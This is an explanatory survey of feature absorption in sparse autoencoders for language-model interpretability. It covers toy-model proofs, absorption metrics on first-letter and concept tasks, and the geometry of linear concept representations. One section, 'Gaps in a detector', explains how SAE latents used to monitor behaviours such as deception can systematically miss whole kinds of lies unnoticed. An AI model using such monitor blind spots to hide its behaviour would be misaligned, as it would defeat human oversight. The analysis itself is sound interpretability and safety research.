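Next, the researchers made one of the rare features a child of the common one. The child was still present on 5% of inputs, but only on inputs that also contained the parent. This time, the SAE learned the $d = 1$ solution. The parent latent fired when the parent was present without the child, and the child latent's decoder pointed along the sum of the two features. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

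Absorption alters the parent latent's encoder and the child latent's decoder. The parent's encoder gains a negative child component, but its decoder still matches the true parent feature, so someone who compared only decoder directions with the true features would conclude that the SAE had found the parent perfectly. The child's encoder still detects only the child feature, so the latent fires when it should, but its decoder also contains the parent direction. Someone who looked only at when the latents fire could easily miss this.

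Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use this asymmetry to detect absorption, or even to recover the hierarchy. They also warn that encoders and decoders may differ for other reasons. Superposition is presumably one of these, since an encoder direction may pick up less interference from neighbouring features if it points slightly away from them.

### A parent of varying strength

Features in a language model are unlikely to have the same strength every time they appear. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the parent's strength vary around 1 while keeping the child's fixed. The table shows how the two latents responded to some sample inputs:

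| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

In partial absorption, the parent latent still fires when the child feature is present, but only weakly, and it stops firing once the parent feature drops below a certain strength.

The formula for decoders of length 1 fits these numbers well. The child latent fires at $\sqrt{1+d^2} = 1.27$, so $d \approx 0.78$. This means it adds about 0.78 of the parent direction every time it fires, whatever the parent's strength. The parent latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 for a parent of strength 1 and 0.12 for one of strength 0.9. At strength 0.75, the child latent alone adds slightly too much. The parent latent's activation can't be negative, so it can't subtract the excess. It stays at zero, and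 a small error remains.

This also suggests why $d$ stayed below 1. A child latent with one fixed direction can't adjust the ratio of parent to child. A larger $d$ would reduce the L1 penalty more on typical inputs, but it would add too much of the parent direction on more of the inputs where the parent is weak.

Chanin and colleagues found a milder form of partial absorption when they let the child feature appear without its parent in 5% of the child's occurrences, with all strengths fixed at 1. On inputs with both features, the parent latent fired at 0.67 and the child latent at 1.05, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.32. So features that are close to hierarchical, but not strictly so, can produce some absorption, although here the parent latent still fired on every input that contained the parent.

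Partial absorption makes the choice of threshold important when someone uses the latent as a detector. A threshold of zero would correctly detect the parent in the second and third rows of the table, but a threshold of 0.5, perhaps chosen to filter out noise, would miss both.

### A fixed number of slots

The proof uses an L1 penalty, which TopK SAEs don't have. In a TopK SAE, absorption is useful because it frees one of the $K$ slots. If one latent can represent both "bird" and "owl", the SAE can use the freed slot for something else in the text and reconstruct the activation better.

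Partial absorption affects the two kinds of SAE differently. Every small increase in $d$ lowers the L1 penalty, but the number of active latents stays at two until $d$ reaches 1, when it falls to one. Partial absorption therefore doesn't help an SAE that limits the number of active latents unless the parent latent becomes weak enough to drop out of the top $K$.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with a batch TopK SAE, which applies the limit to the average over a batch instead of to each input. They used 12 perpendicular features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15% of all inputs. The limit was an average of two active latents per input, and the SAE showed clear absorption.

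The average input contained $0.40 + 0.24 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$ features, which exceeded that limit, so an SAE with one latent per feature would have had to drop some of them. Absorption saves one latent on the 24% of inputs that contain the child, which lowers the average to 1.90, under the limit. The freed slots would have been much less useful with a limit of three.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) build a more optimistic theory on this point in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that the SAE may use as many latents per input as there are atomic features present. In the hierarchical version of their theorem, each family has a parent and two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. They prove that any SAE whose loss is close enough to the optimum has one latent that fires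 almost exactly when the parent is present and another for each child. This holds for every family that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of the families that don't fit in the dictionary.

Peng and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict the absorption proof, because under its assumptions absorption has little benefit. Every feature in the input already has a slot, so freeing one helps little. The theorem also allows a child to be stronger than its parent. For a parent of strength $s_1$ and a child of strength $s_2$, absorption requires the parent latent to fire at $s_1 - d\,s_2$. This is negative when the child is more than $1/d$ times as strong as the parent, but a latent's activation can't be negative. So if the child can be many times stronger than its parent, absorption beyond a tiny amount damages reconstruction on some inputs.

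Some of their evidence comes from TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two text-embedding models. As the dictionary grew and two-letter prefixes such as "ab" and "as" got their own latents, the best latent for the prefix "a" got worse at first, then recovered in the largest dictionaries. However, the larger SAEs also had more active latents per input, up to 128 compared with 32 for the smallest. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. In this example at least, the limit on active latents seems to have mattered more than the size of the dictionary.

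This doesn't guarantee that a large $K$ is safe, because nobody knows how many features a language model's activation contains, and the theorem leaves the constant in "common enough" unspecified. The theorem also covers only SAEs that minimise reconstruction error under a limit on active latents. Under an L1 penalty, absorption still lowers the penalty however many latents may fire.

### What the proof leaves open

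Chanin and colleagues prove that full absorption has the lowest loss within one family of SAEs, in which a single number determines both encoders and both decoders. The proof doesn't rule out an SAE outside this family with lower loss, and it doesn't show that training would find the absorbing solution.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites a result from a mathematical research agenda by Lionel Levine. It concerns an idealised problem with no encoder, in which each input gets the best possible activations. With one parent and one nested child, the globally optimal dictionary has one latent along the parent and another along the normalised sum of parent and child. These are the same decoder directions as at $d = 1$.

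*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* extends the idea to any number of features, again without an encoder. With an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1, no local optimum contains a latent that fires only when another latent does, unless the two point in the same direction. A local optimum is a solution that no small change can improve, so the result covers solutions where training might settle as well as the best one.

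The two-feature example gives a sense of why the angle between parent and child makes so little difference. Let the cosine similarity between their directions be $c$ instead of zero. Moving a small amount $d$ of the parent direction into the child latent lowers the parent latent's activation by $d$. The child latent's decoder would become longer by about $cd$, so with its length fixed at 1, the latent has to fire more strongly by that amount. The reconstruction doesn't change, and the L1 sum falls by

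$$(1 - c)\,d.$$

This lowers the sparsity penalty for every $c$ below 1. A pair of latents that faithfully reproduced the hierarchy would therefore always be unstable. Absorption removes the instability by turning "parent" and "child" into "parent without child" and "child", which never fire together.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a poor dictionary can also satisfy it. The paper reports that an SAE for GPT-2 Small had no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on its training data. This agrees with the theory, but the test is lenient, because a pair can pass if the child latent fires clearly without its parent on a single token. Some strict hierarchies, which violate the condition, did appear when the same SAE processed French or German text or computer code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical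 latent was.

Training might also produce absorption by getting stuck at a partial minimum, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone doesn't lower the loss. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study these minima in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their example is a "dog" concept made up of four breeds. If an encoder can make one latent respond to all four breeds, then some encoder can also make it respond to only three and give the fourth its own latent. In their simplified model, where features almost never occur together, such patterns correspond to partial minima.

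Tang and colleagues' explanation differs from Chanin and colleagues'. It involves no sparsity penalty, and its partial minima have a higher loss than the best solution. Its "dog" is also only the set of its breeds, with no direction of its own for another latent to absorb. If Tang and colleagues are right, better training methods could remove some of the gaps in parent latents. Better training wouldn't remove the gaps in the toy model, because they are part of the lowest-loss solution.

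### 256 features in 64 dimensions

Plascencia's own experiment is a much harder test of what an SAE learns in training. It follows a protocol from Levine's agenda that was meant to map when an SAE recovers nested features and when it merges them.

The data contain 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. The protocol groups them into 128 pairs and nests a chosen fraction of the pairs, from none to all. An ordinary feature is present on 1 input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. A nested child is present only if its own 1-in-32 draw and its parent's both succeed, so it appears on 1 input in 1,024. Each SAE has 128, 256 or 512 latents, an L1 penalty, and decoder directions of length 1.

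An SAE counts as recovering the dictionary only if each of the 256 features has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counts as merging two features if it lies very close to a positive mixture of them and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.9 with each.

Plascencia ran the exact protocol for ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size, with 20 random starts each. None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. Only 215 of 51,200 possible individual matches occurred. Across the ten combinations, the typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73.

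These SAEs still reconstructed the data almost perfectly, with codes 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. In the combination with the best alignment for 256 latents, half of the pairs were nested and an average input contained about 6 features, but about 115 latents were active. This count includes any activation above 10⁻⁸, so some of these latents may have contributed almost nothing.

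Doubling the training in that best combination moved the typical cosine similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729, so the poor recovery wasn't simply due to stopping too early. The protocol computes every update from the whole dataset, which is slow, so Plascencia also tried the random batches that researchers normally use. These reached about the same level 64 times faster, which made it practical to run all 165 combinations in the protocol and train a further 3,300 SAEs. Again there were no full recoveries and no merges. A third of these SAEs couldn't have recovered 256 features because they had only 128 latents, but the other 2,200 could have. The best combination matched 4.6% of the features on average.

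### Why the two experiments disagree

The toy model produced textbook absorption, while Plascencia found none at all, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The two set-ups have little in common beyond an L1 penalty and a child that implies its parent:

| | Chanin and colleagues | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 4 in 50 | 256 in 64 |
| Latents | 4 | 128, 256 or 512 |
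| Average features per input | 0.4 | About 4 to 8 |
| Inputs with a given child | 5% | 0.1% |
| Strength of a feature | 1 | 1 to 2 |

Crowding is probably the most important difference. Four features fit into 50 dimensions without overlap, but 256 random directions in 64 dimensions typically have cosine similarities of around ±0.125. A rough calculation, which Plascencia doesn't make, suggests that this much overlap is too much for a single-layer encoder. With eight features active, a weighted sum along one feature's direction picks up interference of about 0.5 from the others, compared with a true strength of 1 to 2. Errors of that size on eight features would add roughly 1 to the loss.

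A dense code avoids the problem. With 128 latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis, an SAE can reproduce any vector exactly. About 64 of them would be active on each input, with a total activation of about 28, compared with 12 for the true features. Even at the largest penalty weight in the experiment, 0.01, the extra activation adds only 0.16 to the loss. If this estimate is about right, the diffuse phase is a reasonable solution to the SAE's optimization problem rather than a failure of training. Plascencia leaves the cause open and lists the encoder, the number of features, the finite data and the path of training as candidates.

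The incentive to absorb was also far weaker. In the derivation, absorption lowers the loss in proportion to $p_{11}$, which is 1 in 20 in the toy model and 1 in 1,024 here. Each nested child appeared only about 256 times in the training set. Nesting a pair also makes its child 32 times rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of hierarchy and rarity, as Plascencia acknowledges.

The strict definitions matter less, although they could miss some cases of absorption. If parent and child are perpendicular, the absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+d^2}$ with the child, which drops to 0.9 only when $d$ reaches 0.48. In Plascencia's data a child can be twice as strong as its parent, so any $d$ above 0.5 harms reconstruction on some inputs. An SAE could therefore absorb nearly as much as the data allow without meeting the definition of a merge. But most features were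 so far from any latent that a looser definition would probably not have revealed much orderly absorption.

Plascencia's result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly while recovering almost none of the true features, and that a theorem about the best dictionary may not describe the one that training produces. It doesn't show that hierarchy is harmless, because absorption needs a latent that tracks the parent, and these SAEs had very few latents that tracked anything. The toy model shows that training can find the absorbing solution when there are no other obstacles. Neither experiment measures how often absorption happens in a language model, where the features are crowded but SAEs do learn many latents that people can interpret.

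The diffuse phase may also be specific to L1 SAEs. Tang and colleagues tested several SAE designs on artificial data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each present in 1% of inputs. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a similarity above 0.95 with it. The L1 SAE recovered none of the features, and its best matches had an average similarity of 0.21, while a TopK SAE recovered 85%. Their data had 1.3 features per dimension and Plascencia's had 4, so a TopK SAE might not do as well on his. Plascencia lists other SAE designs among the next things to test.

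## Absorption measured in language models

Researchers knew the features in the toy models, so they could easily see which latent had failed to fire. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so to find absorption there, researchers need a parent feature they can check for on every token without relying on the SAE. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word.

### Why first letters

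The word "short" starts with S in every context, so labelling it takes no judgement, and "starts with S" is a strict parent of "short". Deciding whether a token refers to an animal is harder, since "jaguar" can also mean a car.

Chanin and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, which accurately identifies the first letters of both short and long tokens. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the residual stream at "dog" and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the rest for testing.

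They compared these probes with the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained smaller sets of SAEs on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The latent chosen for each letter was the one whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. One or two latents usually stood out, but no SAE matched the probe's F1. In the sparsest SAEs, the letter latents were precise but missed many words. In the densest, they fired on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, although this varied by letter.

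### The word "short"

Low recall alone doesn't show absorption, since the SAE might not have represented the letter at all on those words. Chanin and colleagues therefore examined one case closely, in a layer-3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59.

Latent 6510 in this SAE looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most S words but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085's top examples are all variants of "short". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 normally does, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

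To find out whether the model uses this contribution, they ablated each latent, which means setting its activation to zero and measuring the change in the model's answer. They scored the answer by

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l,$$

where $g_l$ is the model's score (logit) for letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE didn't itself change the answer. Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5.

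This might have been because the model needs the word's identity to spell it. So they removed the S component from latent 1085's decoder direction and ablated the latent again. The effect almost disappeared, which shows the S component was responsible for it.

A cosine similarity of 0.12 means that the S direction makes up only about 1.4% of the squared length of latent 1085's decoder direction. In the toy model, where parent and child are equally strong, full absorption gives a cosine similarity of 0.71. In latent 1085, the part specific to "short" is about eight times as long as the letter part, so someone inspecting the latent could easily miss the letter part.

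### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a procedure for counting absorbed tokens:

1. Use k-sparse probing to find the letter's main latents, including any that belong to a clean split such as capital L and small l.
2. Find the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200 of these, take a random sample of 200.
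3. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on those tokens. To save time, they used integrated gradients, which approximates the effect by adding up gradients between a baseline and the actual activation.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words that start with S, and the main latents miss 150 of them. If a single latent clearly takes over on 60 of those, the absorption rate is 6%, although the miss rate is 15%.

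They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. Most absorbing latents had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so almost any cut-off between 0 and 0.05 would work. They expected any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 to work as well as 1.0.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs on both smaller models and TopK SAEs on Llama. In Gemma Scope, wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The rate varied widely by letter and showed no clear pattern by layer.

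Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured absorption at different sparsity levels in 36 TopK and ReLU SAEs on a Gemma model. They used a similar criterion, except that the absorbing latent had to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, 22% to 32% of tokens were absorbed at an L0 of 20 to 40. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more had an absorption rate above 2.4%.

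Absorption in the ReLU SAEs never exceeded 7.8%, but this doesn't make them better. The sparsest ones had low absorption because they had no good letter latent. Their main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent represented the letter on the rest.

Increasing L0 doesn't solve the problem either. The table shows averages over the 26 letters for three TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents:

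| L0 | Tokens on which only a child latent fires | Precision of the main latent | F1 of the main latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 640, the gaps disappear, but the main latent for a typical letter fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. This supports Chanin and colleagues' view that tuning width and sparsity can reduce absorption but won't give a clean letter detector.

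### Why the parent latent stays silent

In the toy model, the parent latent's encoder learns a negative weight on the child, which switches the parent latent off. In the TopK SAEs, by contrast, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the parent latent often had a positive score even on tokens where a child latent fired and the parent didn't. At $K = 20$, the parent's score before the SAE selected its top $K$ latents was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent.

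So the parent's encoder usually does respond to the letter, but stronger latents fill all the slots. At $K = 80$ and above, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, well outside the top $K$. The encoder directions of parent and child were also nearly perpendicular, whereas the toy solution would make their cosine similarity clearly negative. Many of the gaps in TopK SAEs therefore seem to come from competition for slots, not from an exception built into the parent's encoder. Reading the parent's score before the selection might recover some missed tokens, at the risk of more false positives.

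### Partial absorption and later layers

The original metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. In the spelling prompts, the model answers at the end of the text, so attention has to copy the letter there from the word, which happens around layer 18. After that, changing the activation at the word has little effect on the answer, even if an absorbing latent is still active there.

The metric probably undercounts absorption in earlier layers too. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single latent to dominate, so it misses partial absorption and cases where two or three latents share the letter direction.

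Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, replaced the ablation step with a projection. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the probe direction, scaled to length 1. The main latents contribute

$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p},$$

and $A$ is the same sum over the absorbing latents, which must have a positive component along $\mathbf{p}$. If $M$ is smaller than the activation's own component $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}$, the token's score is

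$$\frac{A}{A + M},$$

and otherwise it is zero. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the activation has a component of 10 along the S direction, of which the main latents supply 6 and others supply 3. The score is 3/9, or about 0.33, while the original metric would count no absorption because the main latents are active. If the main latents were inactive, the score would be 1. The calculation doesn't require an answer from the model, so it works at any layer.

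However, this version of the metric no longer shows whether the model uses the absorbed direction. In the settings that Karvonen and colleagues list, any number of latents can count as absorbing, with no minimum contribution, so small accidental overlaps between directions could raise the score. The score could also rise if an SAE never learned a latent for a letter and spreads the letter over many others. This probably explains why ReLU SAEs did worst on absorption in SAEBench but looked good under the stricter criterion of Zhang, Lin and colleagues.

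SAEBench confirms the effect of width on a larger scale. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, and absorption increased with dictionary size in every type, though only slightly in one. It also increased with width in Gemma Scope SAEs of up to a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These tests included layer 19 of the smaller model, which the original metric couldn't be used on.

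There is less evidence on how noisy the scores are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench's general quality metrics and found several unreliable, but left out absorption because that metric diagnoses one specific failure.

### Weekdays, colours and animals

Few researchers have measured absorption on anything except spelling. Cao and colleagues still used the first-letter task in 2026 to evaluate an SAE designed around hierarchies. The most direct exception is *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026), which tested ten families of 4 to 16 members each, including weekdays, countries, colours, languages and animals. Dalili and Mahdavi collected natural mentions of each member from web text and other sources, trained a probe for membership of each family, and adapted the SAEBench procedure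 to these probes.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small. "Mean" is the average absorbed fraction, including partial absorption. "Full" is the share of tokens on which every main latent is inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the probe direction.

| Test | L0 of 60 | L0 of 120 | L0 of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letters, mean | 9% | 25% | 32% |
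| First letters, full | 15% | 21% | 28% |
| Concept families, mean | 49% | 55% | 66% |
| Concept families, full | 30% | 30% | 27% |

(Full absorption can exceed the mean because the mean only counts absorbing latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to the probe, while full absorption accepts 0.025.)

Absorption is higher for the concept families than for first letters in almost every comparison, so it isn't peculiar to spelling. But the family figures may include some ordinary splitting. If an SAE has a separate latent for each colour and has never had a general one, the procedure could pick a few of the separate latents as the main ones and count the remaining colours as absorbed, although no general colour latent has stopped firing on them. The results can also vary a lot between training runs. For TopK SAEs at an L0 of 120, mean family absorption was 53%, with a standard deviation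 of 18 percentage points over three runs.

It is also odd that mean absorption rises with L0 here, whereas it falls in Gemma. Dalili and Mahdavi don't explain this. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found different patterns in the small model Pythia-160M, and suggested that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, used WordNet families, but they use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which the children lose their own latents and only a shared parent latent remains. Suppose $k$ children of the same parent are active at once, each with an offset of length $\alpha$. Giving each child its own latent costs $\lambda k$ under an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per latent. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, which is cheaper when

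$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Using the parent alone is never advantageous when only one child is active. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared how closely the decoder directions of Pythia-160M SAEs matched each family's shared direction and its individual children. On held-out WordNet families, the difference between the two matches followed the ordering their theory predicted, with rank correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Random groups of words didn't show this pattern. The comparison is good evidence that semantic families affect an SAE's dictionary, but it doesn't measure how often a parent latent fails to fire.

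Measurements on larger models are also scarce, and they use the first-letter task. Besides the Gemma-2-9B results, Dalili and Mahdavi tested a published ReLU SAE for Mistral-7B and found mean absorption of 66% and full absorption of 17%. Both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Is spelling a fair test?

First letters are arguably a strange hierarchy. A letter has thousands of children, many of them common words with their own latents, while "season" has only four. Spelling also matters little in most text, so representing it well may be less useful to an SAE than representing animals or countries.

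The derivation of absorption doesn't depend on any of this, since "owl" implies "bird" as strictly as "short" implies "starts with S". The concept-family results, despite their problems, also suggest that absorption occurs for concepts. So I think the first-letter experiments are good evidence that absorption happens in real SAEs, but a rate of 25% for letters shouldn't be used as an estimate for birds. The number of children, their frequencies and their strengths relative to the parent could all change the rate.

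The letter labels are also imprecise. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the latent that best covered a letter often fired on tokens with that letter near the start. The latent for B, for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". It missed many Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". No other latent had absorbed these verbs, and Gemma seems to encode their first letter only weakly. The absorption metrics exclude most such cases because they include only tokens on which the probe detects the letter.

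### Gaps in a detector

Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent to detect a behaviour, such as deception or bias. People usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so they don't see the texts on which it doesn't activate.

Automated checks have the same weakness. In SAEBench's version, a language model writes a description of the latent and then predicts which of 14 new texts activate it. Four of these texts are chosen because they activate the latent, and the other ten are random. If a "bird" latent does not activate on owls and one text in 10,000 mentions an owl, there is about a 0.1% chance that any of the ten random texts will reveal the gap.

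The misses are also concentrated in particular children, which makes them worse than random errors. Suppose a detector misses 5% of bird mentions. If the misses are independent, a text that mentions birds three times escapes detection with a probability of $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. If the missed 5% are all owls, every text about owls escapes, however many times it mentions them. A "deception" latent could similarly detect most lies but miss every lie of one common kind.

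A linear probe avoids this problem because it reads the activation directly, so it doesn't matter which latent carries the parent's direction. In the first-letter experiments, the probe had a higher F1 than the best latent in every Gemma Scope SAE. Probes can still miss kinds of the behaviour that their training examples leave out. They also need labels, but so does any test of a latent's recall, and anyone with enough labelled examples for that could train a probe instead. Latents therefore seem more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for than for showing that a known behaviour is absent.

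Absorption also complicates circuit analysis, in which researchers try to explain a model's output by tracing a small set of latents that cause it. The trace would pass through latent 6510 for most S words, but through latent 1085 for "short" and through other latents for other absorbed words. A researcher might conclude that the model stores the spelling of each word separately, when it uses a common S direction. A full account of the spelling task would also need many more latents than one per letter.

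Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the correct letter to zero and giving the latent for another letter its usual activation. In the best SAEs, this often made the model name the new letter, but the effect was complete for some tokens and absent for others. Absorption would help to explain this, since setting an already inactive latent to zero doesn't remove the letter direction carried by another latent.

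## Categories as polytopes and hierarchy as right angles

The 3-4-5 example assumed that the vector for "animal" is at a right angle to the vector for whatever distinguishes a bird from other animals. Choe and colleagues derive that right angle from a definition of what it takes for a vector to represent a concept and from how a language model predicts the next token. Their theory is about how the language model itself represents concepts and doesn't involve an SAE.

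### Odds between two tokens

The last layer of a language model turns the text so far, $x$, into a vector $\boldsymbol{\lambda}(x)$. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $\boldsymbol{\gamma}(y)$ with the same number of dimensions. The dot product of the two is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\boldsymbol{\lambda}(x)\cdot\boldsymbol{\gamma}(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\boldsymbol{\lambda}(x)\cdot\boldsymbol{\gamma}(y')}}.$$

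The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = \boldsymbol{\lambda}(x)\cdot\big(\boldsymbol{\gamma}(y_1) - \boldsymbol{\gamma}(y_0)\big).$$

Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to $\boldsymbol{\lambda}(x)$ therefore changes the log odds by $\mathbf{v}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\gamma}(y_1) - \boldsymbol{\gamma}(y_0))$ whatever the text $x$ is, and most of the theory follows from this.

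### One space for contexts and tokens

Context vectors and token vectors belong to different spaces, and the model's behaviour doesn't fix the angles in either. Suppose two tokens have the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a context has the vector $(p, q)$, so the tokens' scores are $p$ and $q$. If the token vectors change to $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and the context vector to $(p, q-p)$, the scores stay the same and so do the model's predictions, but the angle between the token vectors drops from 90 to 45 degrees.

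The same trick works with any invertible matrix $A$, if we multiply the token vectors by $A$ and the context vectors by the transpose of its inverse. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that the training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for every version. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues more generally that any quantity that changes under a rewrite that leaves the model's function unchanged is a property of the coordinates and not of the model.

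Whether two directions are at right angles depends on the inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. Park and colleagues base theirs on concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, because a word can't make both changes at once. A causal inner product is one that makes every pair of separable concepts perpendicular.

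This choice also merges the two spaces. A concept such as male-to-female has one direction among the tokens ("queen" minus "king") and another among the contexts ("She is the" minus "He is the"). Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product turns these into the same direction if there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

To find such an inner product in practice, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If someone picks a word at random and reveals that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to whitening:

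$$\mathbf{g}(y) = \text{Cov}(\boldsymbol{\gamma})^{-1/2}\big(\boldsymbol{\gamma}(y) - \mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\gamma}]\big), \qquad \boldsymbol{\ell}(x) = \text{Cov}(\boldsymbol{\gamma})^{1/2}\,\boldsymbol{\lambda}(x).$$

The first formula centres the token vectors and rescales them to have the same variance in every direction. The second makes the opposite adjustment to the contexts, so the probabilities don't change.

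Whitened angles pass the test that Yao and colleagues propose, because rewriting the model with a matrix $A$ changes the covariance along with the vectors and leaves the whitened dot products the same. But other causal inner products are possible. In $d$ dimensions, the assumptions leave $d$ numbers free. Park and colleagues set all of them to 1 and note that they have no principle for picking a unique value. Other settings would keep the separable concepts perpendicular but could change the angle between "animal" and "bird".

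### What it takes to represent "animal"

Choe and colleagues treat an attribute as the set of tokens that have it. The set for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". An attribute is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's. A contrast such as dog-to-cat is subordinate to "mammal" because dogs and cats are both mammals.

A vector $\mathbf{v}$ is a linear representation of a concept $W$ if, for every context $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ and every $\alpha > 0$,

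$$P(W = 1 \mid \boldsymbol{\ell} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) > P(W = 1 \mid \boldsymbol{\ell}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Z \mid \boldsymbol{\ell} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) = P(Z \mid \boldsymbol{\ell})$$

for every concept $Z$ that is separable from $W$ or subordinate to it. In other words, adding the "animal" vector makes an animal word more likely and has no effect on which animal it is.

This paper added the condition on subordinate concepts. The older definition only required a concept's vector not to affect separable concepts, and mammal-to-bird isn't separable from "animal", since every bird is an animal. A vector that promoted mammals more than birds could therefore have counted as "animal", even though it blended "animal" and "mammal".

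Suppose that after "I have a", a model gives "dog" a probability of 20%, "parrot" 10% and "car" 70%. Adding some amount of a proper "animal" vector might multiply the odds of every animal against every non-animal by 7. The probabilities would become 50%, 25% and 25%, and "dog" would still be twice as likely as "parrot". If the vector multiplied the odds of "dog" by 14 and those of "parrot" by 7, "dog" would become four times as likely as "parrot", and the vector would also carry information about the kind of animal.

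The second condition has to refer to odds between tokens, because total probabilities can shift even when those odds don't. Suppose that in some context "dog" has a probability of 10%, "chien" 30%, "car" 50% and "voiture" 10%. If we multiply the odds of the animal words against the vehicle words by 4, "chien" remains three times as likely as "dog", and "car" five times as likely as "voiture". But the total probability of a French word rises from 40% to 59%, because the animal words in this context were mostly French.

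This doesn't break the proofs, which use only odds between pairs of tokens, but it does limit what the geometry guarantees about behaviour. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), Park, Nief and colleagues, who include three of the polytope theory's four authors, make this criticism of their own earlier work. They argue that a flat geometry can't fully capture how softmax models represent meaning, and they propose changing a concept by following a curved path. On Gemma-3-4B, following this path disturbed unrelated tokens less than adding a fixed vector did.

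### How a concept gets a length

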